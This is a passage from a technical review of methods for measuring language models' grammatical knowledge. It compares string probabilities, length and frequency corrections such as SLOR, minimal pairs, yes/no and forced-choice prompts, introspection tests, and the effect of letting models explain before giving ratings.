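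### Testing whether models report their own probabilities

A shrinking gap could mean that larger models are better at reporting what their probabilities contain, or that they are answering from another source, such as what textbooks and linguists have written about grammar. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. They say a model introspects when its answers carry information about its own probabilities that a nearly identical model's probabilities would not provide.

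They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 pairs of sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* that differ by one word. The direct preference for sentence $S_1$ over $S_2$ is the difference between their log probabilities:

$$\Delta_{\text{Direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the prompted preference they used eight questions, all with 1 or 2 as the answer. Five showed both sentences and asked, for example, which was more acceptable. One even asked "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" The other three asked whether a single sentence was grammatical, whether it was acceptable, or whether the model would produce it. For a question about both sentences, let $p_1$ be the prompt that lists $S_1$ first and $p_2$ the prompt that lists it second. The preference is then

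$$\Delta_{\text{Meta}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{“1”} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{“2”} \mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{“2”} \mid p_2)}{P(\text{“1”} \mid p_2)}\right]$$

Suppose a model gives $S_1$ a probability of .9 when it comes first and .6 when it comes second. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.41, and the preference is their average, 1.30. A model that gives "1" a probability of .8 in both orders gets 1.39 and −1.39, which average to zero, so a bias toward the first option cancels out. For questions about one sentence, the researchers subtracted the result for the bad sentence from the result for the good one, which cancels a general tendency to say yes.

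Both methods were accurate. Models below 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, and those from 70 billion up did better with prompts. We can calculate the accuracy that Song and colleagues' regression predicts at different sizes, assuming that it measures size in billions of parameters:

| Parameters | Direct probabilities | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 84% | 76% |
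| 7 billion | 85% | 83% |
| 70 billion | 85% | 89% |
| 405 billion | 86% | 93% |

Direct accuracy barely changes, while prompted accuracy rises 17 points. This is roughly what we'd expect if small models already have most of the grammar and larger ones mainly get better at answering. The predicted lines cross at about 14 billion parameters, and the data include no models between 32 and 70 billion, so 70 billion is only a rough boundary.

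The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two accurate methods would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about .25 across models and prompts. If both methods are right on 85% of pairs, chance agreement is .85² + .15² = .745, and a kappa of .25 means they agree on about 81% of pairs. The prompts would then also get wrong about 36% of the pairs that the probabilities get wrong. If the errors were unrelated, this overlap would be only 15%, so the two methods share some weaknesses, but most of their errors fall on different pairs.

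### Comparing a model with its near-copies

Low agreement doesn't rule out introspection, because a model could report its own probabilities badly and still report them better than it reports other models' probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore correlated each model's answers with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. They used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the results disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right can't be used to tell which model's probabilities an answer reflects.

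A model's answers might match its own probabilities better than other models' only because the other models were trained on different text or have a different design. The fairest comparison is therefore with a nearly identical model. The OLMo 2 developers released such models at 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same data in different orders.

The models showed no special access to their own probabilities. Within a single model, answers and probabilities never correlated above .25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of unrelated models, but only by .03. They matched its own probabilities no better than those of its near-copies or other models in its family. Among the OLMo models, the estimated advantage for a model's own probabilities was −.011 on the 294 pairs and .001 on the full set.

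Song and colleagues then repeated the test with word prediction, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Introspection should have been easier to detect with random strings, because there is no right answer for all the models to agree on, but they still found no sign of it.

### How much the null result supports

Song and colleagues conclude that the explicit knowledge in a model's answers is separate from the implicit generalisations it uses to produce text. They acknowledge that their result is null and that another setting, such as larger closed models, might give a positive one. Pasternak raises the same concern about drawing conclusions from null results.

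I think the comparison between near-copies is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a model's answers do depend on its own probabilities, plus a lot of noise, so that the two correlate at $r$. If a near-copy's probabilities correlate with the model's own at $\rho$, the answers should correlate with the near-copy's probabilities at $r\rho$. The model's advantage in predicting itself is only

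$$r - r\rho = r(1 - \rho)$$

With $r = .15$, about the level among the OLMo models on the 294 pairs, and $\rho = .95$, the advantage is .0075. A test could easily miss an advantage this small, and Song and colleagues' regression tables give no standard errors, so readers can't tell how small an advantage their test could detect. The comparison needs near-copies to rule out other explanations, but their similarity also hides most of the effect.

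Song and colleagues controlled for similarity between models in a regression on the full set, but this doesn't solve the problem. If a model's answers are a noisy version of its own probabilities, similarity alone explains why they match other models' probabilities less well, leaving no extra advantage for the model itself.

The full set, however, provides some evidence against this kind of noisy report. If the answers were such a report, other models' probabilities should have matched them about as well as the model's own did, at a given level of similarity. Instead, the probabilities of unrelated models and of models in the same family matched them better, by about .05. This suggests that the answers draw on something that models have in common, which could include facts about grammar from their training text. But the question is least settled for the models that answer best, those with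 70 billion parameters or more. Their corresponding differences were within about .02 of zero, and there were no near-copies to compare.

In models with 70 billion parameters or more, prompted answers were more accurate than string probabilities, which is a further reason to think that the two draw on different information. If string probabilities contained all of a model's competence, and prompting only added a chance of misreporting it, the answers would be at most as accurate as the probabilities. Either string probabilities understate what these models have learned about grammar, or the answers also draw on another source.

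### Later evidence on self-report

No later study in this literature has found that a model has special access to its own knowledge of grammar. Most of the newer work concerns other kinds of self-knowledge. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a way of learning about one's internal states that is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and you read the thermometer when you wake, you can correctly report whether you have a fever, but you haven't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

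In one study, four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither kind of judgment beat chance.

An acceptability question has the same weakness as the thermometer, since everything needed to answer it is in the prompt. A model can judge "Every child have studied" without consulting the probability it would assign to that sentence. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found this kind of problem in experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers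 given only the input did just as well, so the models' success didn't require access to their internal states.

Other studies report positive results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Song, Mahowald and Hu's result with an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) lists further studies in which models described rules they had learned in training or detected changes that researchers had made to their internal activity. These results weaken the claim that models can't introspect at all. But Binder and colleagues trained their model for the task, and an ordinary rating prompt involves no such training.

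Pasternak argues that a model's answers could be evidence about its language even without introspection. A model may use different knowledge to interpret input than to produce output. Prompts would then test something like comprehension, while string probabilities would test something like production. This would explain why the two methods disagree so often, and why forced choice beat probabilities by a wide margin in some of the larger models Pasternak tested. But Pasternak's experiments tested how well each method works with unusual formatting, and they can't distinguish a comprehension grammar from memorised facts about grammar.

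### From two answers to seven

These experiments all used questions with two possible answers, so applying their results to seven-point ratings requires extrapolation. An integer-only prompt resembles the single-sentence questions on which models did worst, and it also requires the model to interpret what a 3 or a 5 means. A model could rank two sentences correctly and still rate both inaccurately.

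On the other hand, a rating can preserve a difference that a yes or no loses. Whether ratings track string probabilities better or worse than two-way answers do is therefore an empirical question. Researchers could test it by using the difference between two expected ratings in place of $\Delta_{\text{Meta}}$:

$$\Delta_{\text{Rating}} = R(S_1) - R(S_2)$$

They could run this on the OLMo models, but not on the closed models that Cuneo and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues tested.

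## Whether string probabilities are a better standard than ratings

With an open model such as OLMo, a researcher can get both a rating and a string probability for the same sentence. When the two disagree, the researcher can mostly trust the probability for comparing two closely matched sentences, because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a rating prompt. But a raw probability has serious faults as a score for a single sentence, which is what an integer-only prompt collects.

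### Length and rare words

Every added word lowers a sentence's string probability, which is probably one reason the threshold Leivada and colleagues looked for worked so badly. Rare words also lower it. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) compares "He is a citizen of France" with the same sentence about Tuvalu. The two are equally long and equally acceptable, but the second will usually be less probable because people write about Tuvalu less often.

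No probability cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues point out in their 2025 analysis of string probability that grammatical sentences have no maximum length. For any ungrammatical sentence, a model therefore gives a lower probability to infinitely many grammatical ones.

The usual correction is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio. It compares the probability of a sentence with what the frequencies of its words alone would predict, then divides by the number of words:

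$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P(s) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f(w_i)}{n}$$

Here $f(w_i)$ is the share of all words in a large body of text that are $w_i$. (In practice researchers count tokens.) Take the good sentence "She visited Tuvalu" and the bad one "She visit France", with invented natural logarithms:

| | First word | Second word | Third word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She visited Tuvalu", log probability in context | −4 | −8 | −11 | −23 |
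| "She visited Tuvalu", log frequency | −5.5 | −9.5 | −15 | −30 |
| "She visit France", log probability in context | −4 | −11 | −5 | −20 |
| "She visit France", log frequency | −5.5 | −9 | −9.5 | −24 |

By raw probability the bad sentence wins easily, since a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable. SLOR reverses the order:

$$\frac{-23 + 30}{3} = 2.33 \qquad \frac{-20 + 24}{3} = 1.33$$

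Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated, between each word and the words before it. "Tuvalu" is far more likely after "She visited" than in text overall, and the increase is similar for "France" after "She visit". "Visit" is the only word in either sentence that is less likely in its position than its frequency would predict.

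Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, traces SLOR to a 2012 paper by Pauls and Klein on another task. Lau, Clark and Lappin applied it to acceptability in 2017. They collected people's ratings of good sentences and of sentences damaged by machine translation into another language and back. Their best model, a recurrent network that predates the current generation, reached a correlation of .53 with the ratings, but only with a correction like SLOR.

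### How much to correct

SLOR subtracts the whole frequency term for every model, however good the model is at predicting rare words. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, estimated the size of the correction instead. Their score, called MORCELA, is

$$\frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{\ell}$$

where $p$ is the sentence's log probability, $u$ is the sum of its log frequencies and $\ell$ is its length. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ this is SLOR. They fitted $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to people's ratings of 1,450 of the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences, separately for each of 14 or so open models from two families, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

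The best $\beta$ was always below 1 and the best $\gamma$ always above 0, so SLOR overcorrects for both frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because they are better at predicting rare words from context. MORCELA's correlation with people's ratings was up to .17 higher than SLOR's and up to .33 higher than raw log probability's. For the models with the largest gains, Tjuatja and colleagues' figures imply correlations of very roughly .33 for raw log probability, .49 for SLOR and .66 for MORCELA. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at .86.

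The strength of the correction can determine which sentence scores higher. In the example above, the good sentence scores higher at $\beta = 1$, the two sentences tie at $\beta = .5$, and the bad one scores higher at any lower value. To score single sentences well, a researcher therefore has to take $\beta$ from human ratings, and the probability then no longer measures the model alone.

SLOR also requires word frequencies from the model's training text, which most developers don't publish. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark that still uses SLOR, estimates them for existing models from Wikipedia and a sample of web text. For the model family whose training data isn't public, Tjuatja and colleagues used text generated by the largest model they tested from that family. A simpler score, PenLP, ignores frequency and divides the log probability by $((5 + n)/6)^{0.8}$. This corrects for length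 less strongly than a plain average does. The divisor for a 13-word sentence is 1.9 times the divisor for a three-word sentence, compared with 4.3 times for a plain average.

Even with these corrections, probability is not a good measure of whether an isolated sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets and scored them in five ways. For each score, they computed the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. SLOR and the average log probability per token did best, but no AUC exceeded .75 for either GPT-2 or Llama 3 70B.

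### Why matched pairs need less correction

Hu and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting a string's probability into two parts: how likely anyone is to express that message, and whether the attempt goes wrong. Let $m$ be the message and $\epsilon$ the small chance of a grammatical error in expressing it. For a minimal pair with good sentence $s$ and bad sentence $s'$, their approximations are

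$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

where $A$ depends on how many errors are possible and on how probable the neighbouring messages are, and the analysis treats it as constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message:

$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx -\log(\epsilon A)$$

With $\epsilon = .01$ and $A = .1$, the good sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the bad one, whether the message is common or strange. The messages of unrelated sentences can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million, which outweighs the effect of the error.

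This is also their answer to Leivada and colleagues' threshold test, which they argue a model could fail even if it had learned the grammar perfectly. If so, failing the test doesn't rule out probability as evidence of what a model has learned. But they also concede that people can judge single sentences in a way that raw probability can't.

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested whether pairing removes the effect of rare words by rebuilding all 67 sentence types of BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words. The typical noun, verb or adjective in the very rare set is about 160 times as rare as in the common set. Across seven open models, the log probability of the good sentences fell by an average of 2.58 per word from the common words to the very rare ones, but accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

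The losses were concentrated in pairs that depend on the properties of a particular word. To prefer "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" to "All fitters are toiled by most laymen", a model must have learned that "toil" can't take a person as its object. Losses were very small for agreement, where the word endings show which sentence is correct. Asking the models whether a sentence was grammatical didn't avoid the problem. In syntax, the typical loss was 4.0 points when White and Arase used the probability of a "Yes" answer, against 2.7 with string probability.

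Pairing fails when the two sentences aren't well matched. Hu and colleagues contrast "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A model may well give the second a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia", which would be weak evidence of whether it has learned how reflexives work. In one collection of pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry*, they found "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" paired with a sentence about falling apples. Across their datasets, the models got about 80% of the supposedly minimal pairs right.

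### Nine ways to judge a pair

Even with good pairs, there are several ways to get a model's preference, and ranking them is less simple than Hu and Levy's early results suggested. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods on 67,000 English pairs from BLiMP and 16,000 Chinese pairs from CLiMP, a similar benchmark. The study used six open models for each language, half of them trained to follow instructions.

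Three of the methods score the sentence alone, using its log probability, its average log probability per token, or PenLP. Three others use the same scores but first place the sentence in a template that begins "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." That line is the same for both sentences in a pair, so it can change the result only by changing the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow. A seventh method puts both sentences in one template, with the first labeled acceptable and the second unacceptable.

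The other two methods are prompts. In one, the model sees both sentences and answers A or B. In the other, it sees one sentence and a question about whether it is acceptable, and the researchers compute

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The sentence with the higher value wins. This is a two-point version of the expected rating.

Averaging the six models' accuracies in each language gives the following, with the range across models in brackets:

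| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the bare sentence | 80.3% (77.1–82.5) | 84.4% (80.4–86.8) |
| Log probability inside a template | 83.2% (80.1–84.4) | 86.2% (82.9–87.9) |
| Probability of "Yes" against "No" | 84.4% (73.6–89.0) | 80.7% (76.3–87.2) |
| Choice of A or B | 79.9% (76.5–82.5) | 74.2% (68.0–80.9) |

Scoring the sentence inside a template was more accurate than scoring it alone for every model in both languages. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" was the best method for five of the six models in English, and two of them slightly exceeded the 88.6% that people scored by majority vote. In Chinese, however, it was less accurate than the template for every model, so testing only one language would have given a misleading answer about which method is better.

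Correcting for length by dividing each sentence's score by its number of tokens lowered average accuracy from 80.3% to 77.6% in English and from 84.4% to 74.2% in Chinese. Within a pair, the division favours the sentence with more tokens, regardless of which is grammatical, while the raw scores tend to favour the shorter one. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" was the method least sensitive to a difference in length.

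The two best methods also succeeded on different sentences. The yes/no comparison was usually better on subject-verb agreement and reflexives, and the template was usually better on ellipsis and quantifiers. Ide and colleagues therefore combined five predictions by vote. In English, the model Qwen2 reached 90.2% with three predictions from yes/no prompts and two from templates, compared with 89.2% for the best single prompt or template. In Chinese, it reached 90.5% with two from yes/no prompts and three from templates, up from 88.2%. These gains are small, but they would be hard to explain if one method were just a noisier version of the other.

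Every method had trouble with pairs that contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy fell from 87.9% on other pairs to 71.6% on these, while human accuracy fell only from 89.7% to 83.1%. Word frequency can't explain the difficulty, because SLOR would subtract the same amount from both sentences.

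### Focus, and sentences a model would rarely write

In Pasternak's experiments on stress, asking the model sometimes gave much better results than string probability. The experiments used 282 hand-written sentence pairs. In each pair, both sentences are grammatical and the context decides which is better. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Linguists call the stressed part the focus. Other pairs tested "only", "too", words like "usually", and contrasts such as that between a green shirt and a red one.

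Each pair appeared with focus marked in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, giving 2,256 pairs. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. String probability beat chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller ones it also beat the prompts. But forced choice significantly outperformed it in five cases, four of them with larger Gemma models. The highest score was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B with a forced-choice prompt.

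Pasternak suspected that the marking itself distorted the string probabilities. Models seldom put a word in bold or capitals unprompted, so the probability of such a sentence may depend as much on how often models use that formatting as on focus. In a forced choice, the marked sentences are part of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to be likely to write them. A second experiment therefore used ten invented markers, strings of punctuation placed on either side of the focused word, as in "Lucy only \$:#swam#:\$ yesterday". Accuracy fell for string probability and, in most cases, fell less for forced choice. Forced choice was significantly better in twelve of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five.

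The prediction came out right, which counts in its favour. However, both sentences of a pair contain the same marker, so the effect of its rarity should largely cancel, just as a rare noun's does. The marker's probability also depends on where it appears in the sentence, and that effect doesn't cancel. For a string of punctuation that the model never encountered in training, the effect of position may be little more than noise.

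Choosing between two sentences gave worse results than yes/no probabilities for Ide and colleagues, but better results for Pasternak. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Ide and colleagues showed each pair in one random order and took the model's top answer, so a preference for "A" caused errors. Pasternak ran both orders and added up the log probabilities, which cancels such a preference. The test sentences differ too. A reader can judge "Many girls insulted herself" without seeing an alternative, whereas seeing both versions of the sentence about Phil helps a reader recognize that the capitals are what matters.

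Pasternak suggests that string probabilities test something like production and prompts something like comprehension. If so, the two can disagree without either being wrong, and a researcher would want both. This fits the results above, including the different strengths that Ide and colleagues found. But it doesn't mean that a model has two separate systems, since it processes a sentence with the same parameters whether the sentence is in the prompt or in the reply. Every prompt in these experiments also asks for an explicit verdict, so they test comprehension and the ability to report a judgment together. Pasternak suggests prompts that use a sentence without asking about it, such as a request to write code, which would help to separate comprehension from reporting.

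### Sentences with no natural partner

Probability does worst where researchers can't build pairs. The generics in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* are an example, because "Mosquitoes carry malaria" and "Cars have radios" share no words. For six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the study measured how probable each property was after its subject ("carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes"), calculated SLOR for the whole sentence, and asked for a whole-number rating. These are their correlations with people's acceptability ratings:

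| Measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| SLOR | .29 to .43 |
| Probability of the property | .39 to .46 |
| The model's own rating | .51 to .84 |

The order was the same in every model. Abassy, Feng and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest that the probabilities also reflect word frequency, word length and how often people write such statements. SLOR is supposed to remove the effects of the first two, yet it did worse than the uncorrected probability of the property. People don't bother to write down everything they would accept, and adjusting for frequency or length can't correct for that.

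The same thing happens with sentences that are damaged rather than untrue or odd. Lappin describes a 2026 experiment in which Jang and colleagues asked people and models to rate new sentences, some of them spoiled by machine translation. When the sentences were shown without an image, the prompted ratings of Qwen2.5-7B had a rank correlation of .84 with people's, and those of InternVL3-8B had one of .88. For the two models' length-corrected log probabilities, the correlations were .79 and .72. A third model, LLaVA-1.5, reached only .39 when prompted, although its probabilities also correlated with people's ratings at .72 or more. Lappin attributes the low figure to the model's lack of training in following prompts. This is the kind of failure Hu and Levy warned about, and a researcher with only the ratings would have badly underestimated the model.

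These are small models by current standards. On minimal pairs, Song, Mahowald and Hu found that models of this size did better with probabilities than with prompts. So whether prompting works better than using probabilities depends on the comparison as well as the model. Pairing sentences removes most of the problems with probabilities. Without pairing, even a 7-billion-parameter model's answers can match people's ratings better than probabilities do.

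### A baseline for every sentence

Probability can still give graded scores across different constructions if each sentence has its own baseline. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) did this for coordination islands. English speakers generally dislike questions that take a phrase out of one half of a pair joined by "and", as in "I know what she hates art and loves". But they accept "I know what she looked down and saw", and many cases fall in between.

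The measure starts from two versions of an unfinished sentence, one with "what" and one with "that". After "I know what she looked down and saw", the sentence can end, because "what" is the thing seen. After "I know that she looked down and saw", it needs an object such as "it". If $S$ is the surprisal of the next token, the score is

$$[S(\text{it} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{it} \mid \text{that})] - [S(\text{.} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{.} \mid \text{that})]$$

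Suppose "it" has a surprisal of 9 after the version with "what" and 3 after the version with "that", and the full stop has 2 and 8. The score is (9 − 3) − (2 − 8) = 12, so the model strongly connects "what" with the missing object. For "drank whiskey and played", the values might be 8, 3, 7 and 8, which gives (8 − 3) − (7 − 8) = 6. Whiskey may be a rarer topic than looking down, but it's equally rare in both versions, so the subtraction cancels the effect of its rarity.

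Boguraev and Mahowald calculated this for 33 verb combinations in 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, and compared the averages with existing human ratings on a seven-point scale. The correlations ranged from .54 to .80, which is better than most of the single-sentence scores above, even though some of the models are too small to answer a question sensibly.

The comparison with human ratings is imperfect because people rated direct questions, while the models got embedded ones like those quoted here. Many of the more acceptable combinations also begin with a verb that has no object, such as "looked down", so part of the correlation could come from that one property. The result also can't show that probabilities beat ratings on islands, because nobody asked these models to rate the same sentences.

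### Which measure for which question

String probabilities on tightly matched pairs are the best starting point for testing whether a model has learned a particular contrast, preferably measured with the sentences in a template as well as on their own. They don't depend on the model's ability to report a judgment, and the effects of length and frequency mostly cancel. Adding a yes/no comparison takes little extra work and catches some contrasts that the probabilities miss. If the sentences contain formatting or wording that a model would hardly ever write, forced choice in both orders is probably better, provided the model is large enough to do the task.

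For questions about degree, such as whether one island is worse than another, a researcher needs a difference of differences like Boguraev and Mahowald's. Ratings are the natural measure of how closely a model's judgments follow people's over a varied set of sentences. People's ratings respond to plausibility and style as well as grammar, and a model can be prompted for the same kind of rating. Ratings are also the natural measure for anyone who plans to use a model as a rater, since they won't be using its string probabilities.

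When a closed model returns no probabilities, researchers have only its answers, but they can still borrow from these methods. They can compare ratings within minimal pairs. They can also collect ratings for all four versions of a sentence in a two-by-two design, so that the model's leniency and its reaction to particular words cancel when the ratings are subtracted. An interface that returns even the top five tokens is usually enough to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but not to calculate string probability, because most words in a sentence won't be among the model's five most likely continuations.

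Without any token probabilities, a researcher can estimate the chance of "Yes" by sampling, but it takes many runs. Suppose a model says yes to the good sentence with probability .9 and to the bad one with probability .8. With $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{.9 \times .1 + .8 \times .2}{n}} = \frac{.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Fifty runs give a standard error of .07, too large to detect a difference of .1 reliably. Reducing the error to .025 takes 400 runs. Whole-number ratings lose less information. In the generics study's larger set of 582 statements, the six open models' written acceptability ratings at temperature zero correlated with their expected ratings at .87 to .99.

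Running the same items on an open model is also worthwhile. If its probabilities separate the pairs but its ratings don't, the prompt may be the problem, and a closed model's failure on those items deserves less weight. However, the open model's probabilities can't substitute for the closed model's.

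## Whether forbidding explanation changes the judgment

A researcher who can't see a model's probabilities can still control what the model writes before its rating. Cuneo and colleagues didn't let GPT-4 write anything first, in order to prevent "contamination from unwarranted verbosity". They don't say what the extra words would contaminate, but the rule is practical, because a script can read a bare "5" without searching for it and short replies use fewer tokens. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which used a model to grade hundreds of thousands of texts, cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10 by asking for the score first.

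A bare number also resembles the responses people give in acceptability experiments, where they press a key or click a point on a scale and nobody asks them to justify it. Linguists want a quick reaction rather than a reasoned conclusion, and participants in Dentella and colleagues' first study took about five seconds per sentence.

The drawback is that the model has to finish judging within a fixed number of layers, before it writes anything. A model that writes first can use its earlier conclusions as input to later ones. With the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog, it could write down which animal did what and then rate the sentence. If it may write only a digit, it has to match the three subjects with their verbs inside the layers. The fixed number of layers is probably enough for "Every child have studied", but may not be for harder constructions.

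### Four kinds of reply

Papers often describe a prompt as asking for "a rating" without making clear which of these replies the model gave:

| Reply | What the model has written before the digit | Can that text change the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | Nothing | No |
| Number, then explanation | Nothing | No |
| Explanation, then number | An explanation that the researcher can read | Yes |
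| Hidden reasoning, then number | Reasoning left out of the visible reply | Yes |

A model produces its reply from left to right. If the number comes first, the explanation doesn't exist yet when the model chooses the digit, so it can't affect the choice. (The request for an explanation can, because it is part of the prompt.)

An explanation that a model gives after its rating is poor evidence of how it arrived at that rating. Suppose a model gives "Who did Marcus write a letter?" a 3 and then explains that a "to" is missing. The missing "to" may have lowered the rating, or the model may have rated the question low because it is unusual and then produced the reason a grammar book would give. The model can still draw on its internal activity from earlier in the text as it writes, so the explanation could be right, but we can't tell from the reply. Adding the "to" and asking for a new rating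 is a better test.

An explanation written before the rating can affect it, but may not state the real reason for it. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* used such explanations as a source of hypotheses. Six small models explained their reasoning before rating general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs", and the researchers compared the words in explanations that led to acceptance with those that led to rejection. Acceptances tended to mention that the statement was correct, and rejections that it was inaccurate or too sweeping. The researchers then asked separately how accurate each statement was. In almost every model they tested, these answers predicted acceptability better than any of the factors taken from psychology. Shifting the six small models' internal activity in the direction associated with accuracy also raised the acceptability ratings in all six. The explanations had suggested that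 accuracy mattered, but the researchers needed these two further experiments to establish it.

### Writing first narrows the ratings

When a model explains first, its rating depends on which explanation it happens to write. If $x$ is the prompt and $e$ an explanation, the probability of a rating $r$ is

$$P(r \mid x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\, P(r \mid x, e)$$

Suppose a model would call the Marcus question fine in 60% of its possible explanations and then rate it 6, and would point out the missing "to" in the other 40% and then rate it 3. The average rating is .6 × 6 + .4 × 3 = 4.8. But in any single run the model writes only one explanation before the rating, so almost all of the digit probability will be on 6 or almost all on 3. A researcher has to sample many explanations to estimate the 4.8 average.

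Wang and colleagues had judge models score texts from 1 to 9. When GPT-4o scored texts one at a time without explaining, its score distributions had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points. When it explained briefly first, the average fell to about 0.3.

When Wang and colleagues used the mean score, the language models acting as judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring texts one at a time, reached 79.3% accuracy without an explanation and 72.7% with one. The difference for GPT-4o was small (88.0% without, 87.4% with). When the researchers kept only the most probable score, which is the closest of these comparisons to an integer-only prompt at temperature zero, GPT-4o did slightly better with an explanation (85.1%) than without one (84.0%).

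Explaining first usually helped when the judge had to choose directly between two texts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.2%.

Other studies of judge models report different effects of explanation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* reports that its judge agreed better with human annotators when the score came before the explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that telling judges to give no rationale made their verdicts less consistent in most of its tests. Both results could be right, because a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Neither study tested judgments of grammar.

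### Giving the model the rule

*Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested grammar with forced choices between the sentences of minimal pairs. It opens with an example in which reasoning misled Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". The second is ungrammatical because "ever" has to fall within the part of the sentence that "only" applies to. Sonnet reasoned step by step and paraphrased both sentences, which removed the word order that the answer depended on. It then decided that both were grammatical and picked the second as clearer.

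Scheinberg and colleagues added an explanation of the relevant grammatical rule to the prompt. A large model (Sonnet or OpenAI's o1) first wrote about 250 words explaining the construction to a beginner, and the model being tested received this text before choosing between two sentences. They took the sentence pairs from BLiMP in English, SLING in Chinese and RuBLiMP in Russian, mostly from categories on which GPT-4o had done poorly. They presented each pair three times, once with the grammatical sentence first, once with it second and once with it in a random position. The basic prompt ended with "Please respond with just A or B, do not give commentary or explanations."

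These are the average accuracies over the three languages. The smaller models were GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku and a Llama model.

| What came before the choice | Smaller models | GPT-4o and Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| The model's own reasoning | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| An explanation of the rule | 84.8% | 95.2% |
| The explanation, then the model's own reasoning | 90.4% | 96.2% |

Letting the models explain their reasoning added only one to three points on average. On the English pairs, the effect ranged from a gain of 10.8 points for Haiku to a loss of 5.2 for GPT-3.5. Giving the models an explanation of the grammatical rule added more, even though they still had to answer with a single letter. With both changes, the gap between smaller and larger models shrank from 13.0 points to 5.8.

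The content of the explanation mattered, not just the added text. GPT-4o scored 78.0% on the English pairs with no explanation and 90.2% when it first read only the relevant one. It scored 75.8% after reading about an unrelated construction and 77.8% after reading the explanations for all the English constructions at once.

The method helped most with rules that depend on a particular word, such as the Chinese rule that the question particle "ma" can't appear with "haishi" ("or"). GPT-3.5 got 18.7% of the sentence pairs for that rule right with the basic prompt, well below chance, and 100% when the prompt included Sonnet's explanation. The method helped much less with English islands, where the model first has to identify the parts of the sentence correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy on islands rose from 77.2% to at most 82.1%.

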